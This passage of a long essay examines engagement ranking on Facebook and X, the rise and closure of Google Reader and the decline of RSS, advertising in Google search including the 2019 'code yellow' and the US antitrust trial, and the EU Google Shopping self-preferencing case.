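Users who saw advertisements spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook than those who did not. Removing the advertisements therefore increased the time people spent on Facebook by about 10 per cent, but did not detectably increase how much they valued it. This counts against any argument that treats extra time as proof of extra benefit.

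The study found no significant difference, but its data are compatible with advertisements reducing Facebook's value to users by up to about $3.06 a month, or increasing it by up to $1.25. Facebook's average revenue at the time was $3.18 per user per month worldwide. Advertisements could therefore have cost users nearly as much as they earned the company without the study detecting it, although the most likely figure is much lower.

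Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and another had worked there during the research. That is a reason for caution, but outsiders could not have run the experiment, and the method is standard. People's answers to the offer may also not match what they would do. The researchers e-mailed real offers to 381 of the people who had said yes, and only 113 completed the month, though some probably never saw the e-mail. A mismatch between answers and behavior would distort the comparison only if it affected the two groups differently.

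The experiment also doesn't test how advertising may influence the rest of the feed. Both groups used a service whose owner earns more when people stay longer, and Facebook chose its ranking with all its users in mind. Removing the advertisements from one person's feed does not remove the incentive to keep people on the service. The study suggests that seeing advertisements makes users only slightly worse off, but it provides little evidence about how a ranking financed by advertising affects them.

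### Whether people are better off

People use ranked feeds more, which is a reasonable first argument for engagement ranking. Even users who had chosen X's chronological feed used X more when researchers moved them to the ranked one. Twitter users said they wanted the tweets its algorithm chose slightly more than the newest tweets, so the extra use was not entirely against their wishes. Chronological feeds also have biases, since an account that posts ten times a day takes up ten times as much room as one that posts once. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed did and, according to *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, more political content from like-minded sources. Months of ranking did not measurably increase people's hostility to their political opponents or, on X, make them less satisfied with their lives.

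The case against engagement ranking is that people seem to get little from the extra time they spend. On Twitter, ranking raised stated preference by 0.06 standard deviations overall but lowered it for political tweets. X's ranking increased use without a detectable gain in well-being. If people valued ranked feeds as much as their engagement suggests, they ought to report some of that value when researchers ask. Revealed preference is also weaker evidence when the ranking has influenced whom people follow, because their later clicks partly reflect what the ranking showed them earlier.

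Critics of engagement ranking have the stronger case on politics. Engagement ranking showed people angrier posts, which they wanted less, and demoting the most hostile posts improved how people felt about political opponents, at least for a week. For entertainment and everything else, the evidence suggests that engagement ranking gives people a small benefit but takes up a lot of their time. Whether the benefit is worth the time depends on what people would have done instead, which none of these experiments measured.

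Ranking by stated preference has not been tested as seriously. Milli and colleagues could only rearrange twenty tweets, and nobody used the reranked feed over time. A platform could give a random group of users a feed ranked by their survey answers for several months, then use the method of Brynjolfsson and colleagues to measure how much they would have to be paid to give it up. People might value that feed more but use it less, in which case a company paid by advertisers would have to choose between the feed users value more and the one they use more.

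## Google Reader and the decline of subscription feeds

Facebook and X still ran the chronological feeds in those experiments, and could change or withdraw them at any time. Subscription feeds give people more control because users choose every source, and a program called a feed reader collects new items directly from each site. Google Reader, launched in 2005, became the best-known feed reader. Subscription feeds probably began to decline before Google closed it in 2013, although many people blame the closure. Google had also contributed to the decline well before then.

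### How a feed works

The usual format for a feed is RSS, short for Really Simple Syndication, which began at Netscape in 1999. A website lists its latest items in a file that software can read. The RSS Advisory Board's *RSS 2.0 Specification* (2004) requires this file to have a title, a link to the website and a description. Each item needs only a title or a description. A typical item might give the headline "Council approves new bridge", the address of the article, a one-sentence summary, the time of publication and a unique identifier. A feed reader can check the identifier to avoid showing the same article twice, even if the site has edited it.

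To subscribe, the user gives the feed reader the address of the file. According to Dublin Core, an organisation that sets standards for describing documents, the program then fetches the file periodically and shows any new items. The newest items usually come first, and the user can sort sources into folders. Nobody has to predict what the user will like, and when the user unsubscribes from a source, its items stop appearing.

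A feed reader of this kind is simpler than the filtering agents of the 1990s, because it follows a list without learning anything. But users can easily move the list, since most readers can save it as a file in a common format, OPML, which a rival program can load. Firefly's members could use their profiles only within Firefly's own network.

### What Google Reader added

Chris Wetherell, a Google engineer, started work on a prototype of Google Reader in late 2004. According to persistent.info's *Google Reader Social Retrospective* (2011), by Mihai Parparita, Reader's technical lead from 2006 to 2010, the prototype included a "People" tab that showed what everyone else on the system subscribed to and read. The tab was gone by the public launch in October 2005, but the team spent much of the next five years rebuilding the idea.

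A redesign of Google Reader in September 2006 added unread counts and one-click sharing. In December 2007 Google began showing people's shared items to their contacts on Google Talk, its chat service. Sharing rose by 25 per cent overnight, but some users complained that they could not opt out. Google added comments in March 2009, then "likes" and the ability to follow other users in July.

Sharing let people find things outside their own subscriptions. As with Tapestry in the early 1990s, they had to know whose judgement they trusted, and those people did the filtering.

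Reader was still growing in September 2010, when Google published a graph showing weekly users at an all-time high after a pause earlier that year (Softpedia, 2010). The total number of users is less certain. 9to5Google (2023) gives a peak of more than 30 million, but other accounts describe an audience that never reached the tens of millions.

### Google+ and the closure

Brian Shih, a former product manager for Reader, recalls in *Ex-Google Reader PM on Why is Google killing Google Reader* (2013) that Google threatened to take away Reader's staff at least three times, usually to build another social product. In 2010 that product was Google+, its competitor to Facebook. Shih says most of Reader's engineers chose not to join Google+. Even so, by early 2011 Google was fixing only critical problems in Reader, which had never had more than about a dozen staff.

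In October 2011 Google removed friends, following, shared items and comments from Reader and directed people to Google+ for similar functions. Google said this would help it "focus on fewer areas", according to *A final farewell*, the archive of Reader's official blog. Users could export their subscriptions and shared items but not the groups in which they had discussed what they read, and Google+ showed shared articles on a separate site that some users rarely visited. *Despite Niche Protest, the New Google Reader Retires Native Sharing* (Scott, 2011) reports that a petition to keep the old functions drew 10,000 responses. Buttondown's *Google Reader was building the wrong future* recounts that nine people and a toddler demonstrated in Washington. People in Iran had used the sharing functions, which the government could not easily block, to pass on news.

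Google also stopped promoting the service. Parparita remembers fixing a small fault in 2011 and announcing it from Reader's Twitter account. A marketing employee then told him to get approval for all future tweets, because the head of Google+ wanted to limit communication about Reader in case users thought Google was still working on it. The account's next tweet announced the closure, according to persistent.info's *10th Anniversary of Google Reader Shutdown* (2023).

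Google announced on 13 March 2013 that it would close Reader. Hölzle (2013), in *A second spring of cleaning*, gave Reader one paragraph in a list of closures, saying that it had "a loyal following" but that "over the years usage has declined". Google wanted to concentrate on fewer products.

The people who built Reader mostly accept that usage fell, but not that this fully explains the closure. Shih, who had left Google by then and called his account speculation, guessed that people used Reader less after it lost its sharing functions. Reader then supplied less material to Google+, and supplying that material may have been Google's main reason for keeping it. In *Lockdown* (2013), Marco Arment, a developer of reading software, also believed the official figures but doubted that falling usage was the whole reason for the closure. He thought Reader must have cost Google very little, since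 it had effectively run without staff for years.

Wetherell disagreed about the cost, telling Malik in *Google Reader lived on borrowed time* that Reader depended on Google's web crawler, stored billions of items and had a separate team working on recommendations. He also thought Google had missed an opportunity, because people's subscriptions and reading habits showed which publishers they cared about, but "monetization abilities were never tried". If Google had tried them, Reader might have survived as another service that made money from what it knew about its users' tastes. Users did not pay for Reader and advertisers had little reason to, so it depended on the goodwill of executives.

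### Whether the closure killed RSS

More than 100,000 people signed a petition to save Reader, and many of its users quickly moved to other services. Feedly, a rival reader, said it gained 500,000 users in two days and 3 million in two weeks. NewsBlur grew from about 1,500 users to more than 60,000, and The Old Reader, a hobby project, from 10,000 to 200,000 by the end of April. Even if Reader had 30 million users at its peak, Feedly's two-week gain equaled a tenth of that number. Nobody knows how many of the others stopped using feeds.

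Surveys suggest that reading feeds was never a majority habit. Pew, an American research organisation, found in November 2004 that 6 million Americans, or 5 per cent of adults online, used them (Rainie, *The state of blogging*, 2005). At about the same time, the research company Forrester estimated the figure at 2 per cent of North American adults online. According to CMSWire, a 2005 survey for Yahoo found that 4 per cent of internet users knowingly used RSS, but another 27 per cent read feeds on personalised start pages without realising it.

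Forrester's *The Data Digest* gives the best comparison over time. It found that about 7 per cent of American adults online used feeds at least weekly in 2008 and just over 4 per cent in 2012. *RSS Adoption at 11% and it May Be Peaking, Forrester Says* (2008) reported Forrester's suggestion in October 2008 that growth might be over, with 11 per cent of consumers using feeds at all. Google Reader may have reached its 2010 record by attracting people from other feed readers while total feed use fell.

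The table shows these dates alongside the growth of social networks and smartphones. The Facebook figures come from the company itself, and the smartphone figures come from Pew's surveys of American adults.

| Year | Subscription feeds | Social networks and phones |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Google Reader lets people share with their chat contacts | Apple sells the first iPhone; Twitter becomes popular |
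| 2008 | 7% of US adults online use feeds weekly | Facebook reaches 100 million users |
| 2010 | Bloglines, an older feed reader, announces its closure | |
| 2011 | Google removes Reader's sharing functions; Twitter removes links to feeds | 35% own a smartphone |
| 2012 | Just over 4% use feeds weekly; Apple removes feeds from its Safari browser | Facebook reaches 1 billion users |
| 2013 | Twitter ends its feeds in June; Google Reader closes in July | 56% own a smartphone |
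| 2015 | Facebook ends its feeds | |
| 2018 | Digg Reader, a replacement for Google's, closes; Firefox removes feeds | |

Some influential users were leaving RSS before Google Reader closed, which counts against the claim that the closure killed it. Parparita noticed as early as 2007 that they were giving up feeds because Twitter did the job for them. He could not understand why, since Twitter kept no record of what a person had read, limited posts to 140 characters and did not make links clickable. He later called it "low-end disruption", in which a cruder but easier product takes over a market. The owners of Bloglines gave much the same reason for closing it in 2010, writing that people now got this information through conversations (quoted in MetaFilter's *Being locked in an RSS reader makes less and less sense*, 2010).

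Still, companies' own decisions partly caused the fall in usage. Twitter called feeds "infrequently used" when it dropped them, according to The Drum's *API v1 for RSS, ATOM and XML on Twitter retires* (2013). But it had removed the links to them from its site two years earlier, as The Sociable's *Twitter puts RSS on death row* (2012) pointed out. Google likewise removed Reader's staff and social features before citing its declining use. Facebook dropped its feeds in 2015, according to Feedly's help pages, so people could properly follow another large source only on its own site.

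Firefox is a similar case. Its two feed features were each used in about 0.01 per cent of sessions, according to *Firefox removes core product support for RSS/Atom feeds*, a Mozilla engineer's explanation. The engineer also acknowledges that one feature could not tell whether an article had been read and did not work on phones, and that the other had gone seven years without a significant update. The figure therefore shows that few people used Firefox's tools, but it is much weaker evidence about the use of feeds in general.

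Google's closure of Reader probably sped up the decline. Many other reading apps relied on Reader to fetch and synchronise feeds, so they had to find a replacement or stop working. But Forrester's figures end before the closure, so they don't measure its effect. In *Google Reader Killed RSS*, McKinley (2019) blames the service itself rather than its closure. Arment made a related point in 2013, when he welcomed the closure because he expected it to bring the first serious competition among feed readers in almost a decade.

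### Why most people did not subscribe

People had to put in work before they got anything from feeds. In the Yahoo survey, only 17 per cent of people had ever seen the orange button that marked a feed, and 4 per cent had clicked it. Those who clicked often had to copy the address into another program. Most people who didn't use feeds in 2008 didn't see how feeds were relevant to their lives, according to a summary of Forrester's research quoted in *What's Holding RSS Back?* (bill, 2008), a discussion on a forum for website owners.

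People who persisted with feeds could end up with too much to read. Suppose someone follows 50 blogs that each post once a week and two newspapers that each publish 60 articles a day. The newspapers supply 840 of the week's 890 items, or 94 per cent, making the blog posts hard to find. Folders help, but the user has to set them up and decide what to skip. Reader's unread count made the backlog obvious. Some people tried to clear it every day, while others scrolled until something caught their interest.

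This was an advantage for people who wanted to miss nothing. A commenter on Malik's article used feeds to watch the classified-advertising site Craigslist for rare items that might not appear again for a year or two. Engagement ranking would serve that person badly. But Facebook gave someone with ten spare minutes and no particular aim something to read immediately.

Publishers had their own reasons to prefer other channels. Subscribers who got the full text of each article in a feed had no need to visit the site and see its advertisements, but feeds with only summaries were less useful to subscribers. Google sold advertisements inside feeds, but Reader never made money directly.

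Publishers also had difficulty knowing how many people were reading. A web-based reader fetches a feed once for all its subscribers, as snook.ca's *Feed Subscriber Rates* explains, so a site's records might show one visitor for thousands of subscribers. Google Reader later began reporting subscriber numbers to publishers, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Reader Now Reporting Subscriber Figures*. But those numbers could include people who had not opened the program for months.

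### Podcasts, newsletters and the remaining readers

Podcasts are the most successful use of RSS. An item in a feed can include an "enclosure", which gives the address, size and type of an audio file. A podcast app fetches the feed, finds new episodes and downloads them, just as a feed reader collects articles. Mozilla's *Removing feed support from Firefox* noted in 2018 that podcasts were doing better than text feeds.

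Podcasts avoid several of the problems that held back text feeds. Listeners can find a programme in an app's directory and subscribe with a tap, without seeing the feed's address. Advertisements can be part of the recording, so publishers are paid even when nobody visits their sites. An hour-long episode once a week is also easier to keep up with than 60 articles a day.

Podcasts, however, now depend less on subscriptions. YouTube announced in February 2025 that more than a billion people a month were watching or listening to podcasts on its service, where its ranking influences which programmes people see.

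Email newsletters, like RSS feeds, let readers choose the sender and normally deliver every issue. Readers need no new program, and the publisher can take its list of addresses to another company. Readers can also pay the writer directly. Substack, a newsletter company, said in March 2025 that it had passed 5 million paid subscriptions. It too has added a ranked feed to its app, so its readers now receive some writing they asked for and some that Substack's software selected.

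Feed readers have survived on a small scale. Feedly, NewsBlur and The Old Reader still operate, and a new version of CommaFeed, a free, open-source reader, came out in July 2026. No reliable count of feed reader users exists, partly because many of the programs run privately on users' own machines. NewsBlur lets people follow up to 64 sites for free and sells an annual subscription to those who want more, a source of income that Google Reader never had.

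## How advertising entered web search

Google paid for Reader and most of its other free products with money from the advertisements around its search results. Search engine users type in what they want, which makes their attention valuable to sellers. Someone who searches for "running shoes" may be about to buy a pair.

Search results are either organic, meaning nobody paid for their position, or paid placements, whose position a seller bought. Advertising can affect a search engine in several ways. The company can sell places in the ranking. It can leave the ranking alone but show so many advertisements that few people reach the organic results. Or it can label advertisements so unclearly that people click on them without realising what they are. Critics who warn that AI assistants will follow search may mean any of these, and the evidence for each is quite different.

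### The warning from Google's founders

When Google was still a research project at Stanford University, its founders predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers" (Brin and Page, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, 1998). When they searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phones distract drivers. It ranked highly because of PageRank, their estimate of a page's importance based on the links pointing to it. They thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would struggle to justify this result to its advertisers.

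Brin and Page also described the search engine OpenText, which had reportedly sold the top positions for particular searches. The public objected, and OpenText soon stopped being a serious competitor. They thought the market would tolerate subtler bias, such as a small ranking bonus for friendly companies and a small penalty for competitors, because even experts would struggle to detect it. Rival shopping services later accused Google of demoting them.

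Even a search company that never manipulated its rankings might have a financial reason not to improve them. Brin and Page noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search, which a better search engine would have made unnecessary.

The incentive is real, but the airline example is weak evidence that anyone acted on it. Brin and Page also found that most major commercial search engines returned nothing from the White House website for "bill clinton". The White House was presumably not buying advertisements, so the airline's page may also have been missing because search engines in 1998 were bad. Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine "in the academic realm". They founded Google the same year, and it began selling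 advertisements in 2000.

### GoTo.com sells the ranking

Bill Gross, whose company Idealab started internet businesses, took the opposite approach. His search engine GoTo.com let websites bid continuously for positions in its results, as InternetNews' *And Now, a Pay-to-Play Search Directory* (1998) reported at its launch. The highest bidder for a search term came first, and advertisers paid only when someone clicked. GoTo soon had more than 1,000 advertisers, who paid between one cent and a dollar per click, according to ClickZ's *GoTo.com Claims More than 1,000 Advertisers*. Older search engines had ranked sites using human editors or a formula, but they lacked "a profit stream", Cohen wrote in Time's *Search Engines*.

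Gross had a reasonable argument for selling the ranking. Spammers were filling pages with repeated keywords to trick search engines, and he expected payment to keep them out, according to The History of the Web's *GoTo*. A site that pays for every visitor also loses money on visitors who find nothing they want, so it has some reason to bid only on relevant searches. GoTo was open about its method and published the prices.

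Paid ranking works best when the searcher wants to buy something. The study of phones and driving would probably never have reached the top of GoTo's results, because its authors had nothing to sell.

GoTo renamed itself Overture in 2001 and supplied paid listings to Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN. Yahoo bought it two years later for $1.63 billion, according to The Register (2012).

### How Google's auction works

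Google borrowed Overture's practice of charging per click, as Safari Books Online's *The Cost-per-Click Advertising Model* recounts, but it labelled its advertisements and kept them separate from the organic results. From 2002 it also ranked them differently. Instead of giving the best place to the highest bidder, it multiplied each bid by the advertisement's expected click rate:

score = bid per click × expected click rate

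Google's later formulas also included other measures of quality. Suppose three shops want a single ad slot above the results for "running shoes".

| Shop | Bid per click | Expected clicks per 100 searches | Bid × expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount store | $4.00 | 2 | $8 |
| Running shop | $2.50 | 6 | $15 |
| Department store | $1.50 | 4 | $6 |

GoTo would have given the place to the discount store, which bid the most, but Google gives it to the running shop. The running shop pays only enough to match the runner-up's score, not its full bid, so its price is $8 ÷ 6 = $1.33 per click. If the discount store withdrew, the department store would become the runner-up and the price would fall to $6 ÷ 6 = $1.00.

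In this example, 100 searches bring in $8 under either system, from two clicks at $4 each or six at $1.33 each. But Google's method shows three times as many people an advertisement they want to click. This is the best argument for Google's model, because the company earns more when its advertisements are relevant.

However, a click is implicit feedback and may reflect a tempting headline instead of a good shop. YouTube found a similar problem with video thumbnails. The auction compares advertisements only with one another, although the most useful page for the searcher may be an organic result just below them. It also doesn't determine how many advertisements should appear above the organic results.

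### Whether people could tell the difference

In July 2001 a campaign group, Commercial Alert, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that seven companies, not including Google, were hiding advertisements in their search results. FTC staff replied in *Complaint Requesting Investigation of Various Internet Search Engine Companies for Paid Placement* (2002). They recommended no formal action but wrote to search companies asking for clear labels, and warned that undisclosed payment for a higher rank could be deceptive.

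The seven companies had 12 search sites, 11 of which already separated paid rankings from the rest, but the wording of the labels was often a problem. The staff thought "Sponsored Links" was a step in the right direction, while some sites used labels such as "Resources", "News" or "Spotlight", and others had no label.

The staff treated paid inclusion separately. In this practice, a website pays a search engine to include it in the pool of pages it can show, or to check it more often, without necessarily getting a higher rank. ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 2* defended the practice, arguing that even the best search engines miss good pages and that a paid page can still be useful. The staff agreed that paid inclusion could give people more choice if it did not distort the ranking, so they asked companies to explain it but did not ask them to list the paid pages separately. They found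 that none of the companies using it explained it adequately.

In a Consumers Union survey quoted in the reply, 60 per cent of American internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. In a survey for the BBC, the figure for Britain was 71 per cent. After being told about the fees, 80 per cent of those in the Consumers Union survey said it was important for search engines to disclose them. But 30 per cent also said they would be less likely to use a search engine that clearly marked paid listings, and only 10 per cent said they would be more likely to. A search engine that labelled paid listings clearly could therefore lose users to one with vaguer labels, which is a good argument for a rule covering all search engines.

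Search Engine Land later complained, in *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, that search companies had largely forgotten or were ignoring the FTC's 2002 guidance. In 2013 the FTC wrote again to seven general search engines, including Google, and 17 specialised ones. It warned that paid results had become harder to tell from unpaid ones in recent years, and asked for more noticeable visual cues and labels. It also wanted the same principle to apply to voice assistants and any later form of search.

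People can know that search engines sell advertisements and still fail to recognise one. The 2013 letters cited an online survey in which nearly half of searchers did not distinguish the top advertisements from the organic results, and thought the advertisements' shaded background was white. In 2015 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, showed children who used search engines a page of Google results. Only 31 per cent of those aged 12 to 15, and 16 per cent of those aged 8 to 11, recognised the advertisements, even though each had an orange box with the word "Ad".

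Google has repeatedly changed how it labels search advertisements. Around 2013 it replaced the shaded background with a small yellow "Ad" label on each one, which was arguably clearer than shading that many people could not see. In 2016 it made the label green, the same colour as the web addresses beside it. In January 2020 it changed the label on computers to plain black text and put small site icons in the same position on organic results, so the two looked much more alike. After complaints, Google quickly removed the icons from desktop results. In 2022 it replaced "Ad" with the plainer word "Sponsored". Several of these changes made advertisements look more like organic results, though the labels did not become steadily weaker.

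### More advertisements on the page

Even people who recognise every advertisement have to get past them to reach the organic results. In *For What It's Worth*, Battelle (2007) reread Brin and Page's warning because of the "increasing creep" in the number of advertisements in Google's results. In 2016 Google removed the text advertisements from the right-hand side of its desktop page and began showing up to four, rather than three, above the organic results for some commercial searches. This could push the first organic result further down even if the page had fewer advertisements in total. On a phone, four advertisements can fill the first screen.

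Google also changed its position on paid inclusion. Before the company went public in 2004, its founders told investors that it accepted no payment for search results or for inclusion in them. In 2012 it began requiring shops to pay to appear in its product listings. Google labelled these listings as sponsored and still did not charge for inclusion in its ordinary web results, but shoppers comparing prices in the product listings no longer saw shops that did not pay.

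### The revenue emergency of 2019

The best evidence about Google's internal incentives comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that the Justice Department brought in 2020 and tried in 2023. The case mainly concerned Google's payments to Apple and others to be the default search engine, but government lawyers also published many internal e-mails.

Google says it keeps its search and advertising teams apart so that search engineers can concentrate on users. Search Engine Journal describes a 2017 discussion in which some people on the advertising side complained that the arrangement had "outlived its usefulness", and there was talk of giving the search team "query quotas" that focused on searches likely to earn money.

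In February 2019 the advertising executive Jerry Dischler declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an internal emergency, because the company might miss its target for search revenue. In *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), Darin Fisher, who worked on the Chrome browser, suspected that the spread of Windows 10 and Microsoft's rival browser was a significant cause of the problem. Google had engineers from search and Chrome spend seven weeks investigating why searches had slowed, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a Bloomberg report from the trial.

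Ben Gomes, the head of search, objected the day after Dischler's message. In *Getting ridiculous*, Gomes (2019) told colleagues that the team was "getting too close to the money" and "too involved with ads for the good of the product and company". He wanted more attention to privacy, innovation and keeping users long term.

Gomes also objected to using the number of searches as a measure of success. More searches mean more opportunities to show advertisements, but a good search engine should help people find an answer quickly. Someone who needs three attempts to find a page counts for three times as much as someone who finds it immediately. The company can therefore score better when its product fails, which is a worse flaw than that of YouTube's watch time. In a draft reply to Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, Gomes wrote that Google could easily increase searches by turning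 off spelling correction or improvements to the ranking. He testified that these were things "we would never do", and that he never sent Raghavan the draft. They later agreed to replace the measure with one that counted groups of queries.

The pressure continued after the emergency ended in March. In May, Dischler (2019) wrote that the advertising side wanted to recover revenue lost to fewer searches and was "neutral to mechanism". He asked for details of experiments in search and Chrome so that his team could estimate their effect on revenue. Search Engine Journal quotes an executive's plan for one such experiment, which would show more search suggestions in Chrome's address bar and move them closer to the top. Someone who started typing the name of a website might then search for it on Google instead of going straight there. Reddit users noticed the change and thought it was a bug.

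Gomes left his post about a year later, and Raghavan went on to run both search and advertising. This put one executive in charge of two teams whose separation was supposed to protect users, though this is not evidence that he changed the ranking to increase revenue.

### What the trial showed about prices

Dischler testified in 2023 that changes to the auction had raised advertising prices by about 5 per cent, and perhaps 10 per cent for some searches, and that Google tended not to tell advertisers about such changes. One technique, called squashing, raises a runner-up's expected click rate in the calculation. Suppose Google credits the discount store in the running-shoes auction with 2.4 clicks instead of 2. The store's score rises to $9.60. The running shop then pays $9.60 ÷ 6 = $1.60 per click, which is 20 per cent more for the same place, even though no bid has changed.

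In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that accompany it. He found that Google could raise the price of those advertisements without meaningful competition. Google said it would appeal. In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta ordered Google to disclose material changes to its advertising auctions.

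These findings concern harm to advertisers. Shops may pass some of the cost on to their customers, but a higher price per click does not make the organic results worse. Mehta also accepted that Google had the best search engine in the industry, which makes it hard to argue simply that advertising ruined it. But when there are few serious competitors, the best search engine can still be worse than it would be under a different business model.

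### Google's defence

Google's main defence is that it has never sold its organic ranking. The Star reported that during the trial, Google spokesman Peter Schottenfels said that neither the company's advertising systems nor the advertisements beside a search affect the organic results. Nothing in the e-mails described here contradicts him, as they contain no instruction to raise an advertiser's page or demote a page such as the study of phones and driving. The head of search even resisted a measure that might have rewarded poor results.

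But advertising could still influence search even if the statement is true. Managers can leave every ranking alone and still decide which improvements engineers work on, how many advertisements appear above the results, and how often Chrome suggests a search. Gomes complained in his draft that most of the search team's new staff had gone to projects aimed at growth, and he worried that the team was neglecting research. If he was right, Google may never have built some improvements that would have helped users, and comparing advertisers' positions in the organic results would not reveal this.

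Google's other defence, that relevant advertisements help people, is sound for many commercial searches. A small shop can appear above a famous one by offering what the searcher wants, and ranking by expected clicks gives it a better chance than GoTo did. But the argument is much weaker when people do not realise they are looking at an advertisement, or when a company has to buy one to appear above its rivals in a search for its own name. In the second case, Google is paid to send people to a page they had already asked for, as in Brin and Page's airline example.

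## Google Shopping: a ranking that favoured its owner

In June 2017 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, decided that Google had been penalising rival price-comparison sites for years, much as Brin and Page had warned a search engine might. Google had not sold these sites' places to anyone, but had applied one set of rules to them and another to its own shopping service. The case led to the main European judgments on when a company may favour its own services in this way, a practice called self-preferencing. The judges mostly examined how Google treated other companies, so the case gives less evidence about which ranking would have been best for shoppers.

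### Placement and demotion

A comparison-shopping service collects offers from many online shops so that people can compare prices. Google launched one called Froogle in Europe in 2004, when several rivals were already established. It later became Google Product Search and then Google Shopping. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), a summary of the decision, quotes a 2006 internal Google document: "Froogle simply doesn't work".

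In January 2008 Google began to favour its own shopping service in search results in Germany and the United Kingdom, and by the end of 2013 it did so in 13 countries. When someone searched for a product, Google showed offers from its own service in a box with pictures at or near the top of the page. Rival services appeared only as ordinary links, ranked by algorithms with criteria that pushed them down. Google did not apply these algorithms to its own service. The highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average.

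A search engine may have good reason to demote comparison sites, since clicking on one often leads to another list of links. But Google's own service was also a list of other shops' offers, so the same reason might have applied to it.

Few people reach page four. The ten ordinary results on the first page received about 95 per cent of clicks on such results, and the first result on page two received about 1 per cent. The Commission found that when the first result moved to third place, it lost about half its clicks. It still linked to the same page, so its position, and not just its relevance, must have made much of the difference.

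By 2017 traffic to Google's service had grown 45-fold in the United Kingdom, 35-fold in Germany and 14-fold in Italy. A service that starts with few visitors can multiply its traffic easily, so the losses at rival sites are better evidence. After Google demoted them, some suddenly lost 85 per cent of their traffic in the United Kingdom, up to 92 per cent in Germany and 80 per cent in France. These figures are for particular sites, not an average across rivals. The Commission found that other factors could not explain the drops, and that no site fully recovered.

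The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to stop. Google had to use the same processes and methods to position and display rival services as it used for its own, but the Commission did not prescribe a new design for the results page.

### A better product, and no duty to help rivals

Google argued that it had improved its search results because shoppers could see pictures and prices without first visiting another site. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected this argument in November 2021. According to SCL's *General Court dismisses Google’s challenge to comparison shopping infringement decision*, the judges found that Google had favoured its own service over other services, rather than a better result over a worse one. A rival's results could never have received the same treatment, even if they had been more relevant.

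Google never judged its own shopping service and its rivals' by the same standard. If it had, and its own had come first, it could have argued that it was giving people the best result. The court did not have to decide whether shoppers would have preferred the rivals, and its judgment does not show that they would have.

Google also argued that it had no duty to help its competitors. It relied on *Bronner*, a 1998 case in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. Under that judgment, a dominant company generally must share something it has built only if competitors cannot do without it and a refusal would eliminate competition. Google said the Commission was in effect requiring it to give competitors access to its results page without having proved that these conditions were met.

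The General Court accepted that the page was similar to an essential facility, since rivals had no practical substitute for it. But it considered that *Bronner* did not apply because Google had treated rivals differently instead of refusing to supply them, according to a 2021 summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The judges also thought a search engine was unlike a delivery network. *Google Shopping the General Court takes its position* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2021) explains that the owner of traditional infrastructure benefits from keeping others out, whereas a search engine is valuable because it is open to results from other sources. The court therefore found "a certain form of abnormality" in a general search engine promoting only its own specialised results.

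Some lawyers were uneasy about this reasoning. Chillin'Competition's *The General Court in Case T‑612/17, Google Shopping* (2021) argued that the court had treated the practice as inherently suspicious. The distinction between refusing access and treating a rival differently is also rather weak, because a newspaper that delivers its own copies and refuses to deliver a competitor's is doing both. The argument about openness is more persuasive, because Google had invited people to search the whole web, and most of them could not have known that it exempted one service from its usual ranking.

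In its final appeal, Google disputed the link between its conduct and the likely effects. It also argued that the Commission should have examined whether the conduct could drive out competitors as efficient as Google, according to Hammarskiöld (2024). This test can protect a dominant company from being punished merely for beating less efficient rivals. But it is hard to apply to a comparison site, because the site's cost of attracting each visitor depends partly on how much free traffic Google sends it.

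### Why self-preferencing is not always illegal

The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's appeal (*The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024), but it did not ban self-preferencing in general. EU competition law prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, so a company without one can usually promote its own products. Even a dominant company that favours itself may be competing "on the merits", which roughly means by offering something better or cheaper.

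Google's conduct was illegal because its share of general search exceeded 90 per cent in most of the countries, comparison sites depended heavily on its traffic, and people rarely looked beyond the first page. ADVANT Beiten's *The implications of the GoogleShopping judgement* stresses that Google also combined two practices, promoting itself and systematically demoting its rivals. A court might judge a company differently if it only promoted itself.

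Google won one point in the General Court, which found no proof that the practice had even potential effects on competition in general search, but the court did not reduce the fine.

Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment settles. *Discriminatory Leveraging Plus*, an academic analysis, argues that the Court of Justice prepared the way for treating self-preferencing as an abuse in its own right and set out what a regulator has to prove. The law firm ADVANT Beiten finds it hard to draw any general test for later cases from the judgment. Under either reading, a regulator must prove a great deal about each market, and the Google case took almost 14 years.

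### Bidding for a place in the box

To comply with the 2017 decision, Google let other comparison services bid for places in its shopping box. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* describes how the auction works, based on a later Commission decision. A shop gives its product list to a comparison service and pays it to advertise the products. The service chooses which offers to bid on, and Google removes any that fall below its relevance and quality thresholds. The remaining offers compete in an auction in which Google Shopping also bids. Google shows the box only if it is likely to do better than the text advertisements it would replace. The winning service pays for each click and may pass the cost on to the shop.

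The same rules apply to every bidder in this auction, but Google Shopping has an advantage because its payments stay within Google. Suppose a shop pays a comparison service 50 cents for each visitor (the figures are invented). If 1,000 visitors come through organic results, the service keeps the whole €500. If it has to pay Google 40 cents for each visitor, it keeps only €100. When Google Shopping wins at the same price, its €400 payment goes to another part of Google, so the company as a whole receives the full €500, compared with €400 when a rival wins.

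Winning a place usually does not bring shoppers to a rival's site either. Most of the advertisements are labelled "Shop now" and lead directly to the shop. Those labelled "Compare offers", which lead to the comparison service, fill an insignificant share of the places. Advertisements for a comparison site as a whole appear only after the shopper clicks a separate "Comparison Sites" button. A rival could win many places in the box and still be little more than a bidding agent for shops, so counting those places would exaggerate how far the auction had restored competition.

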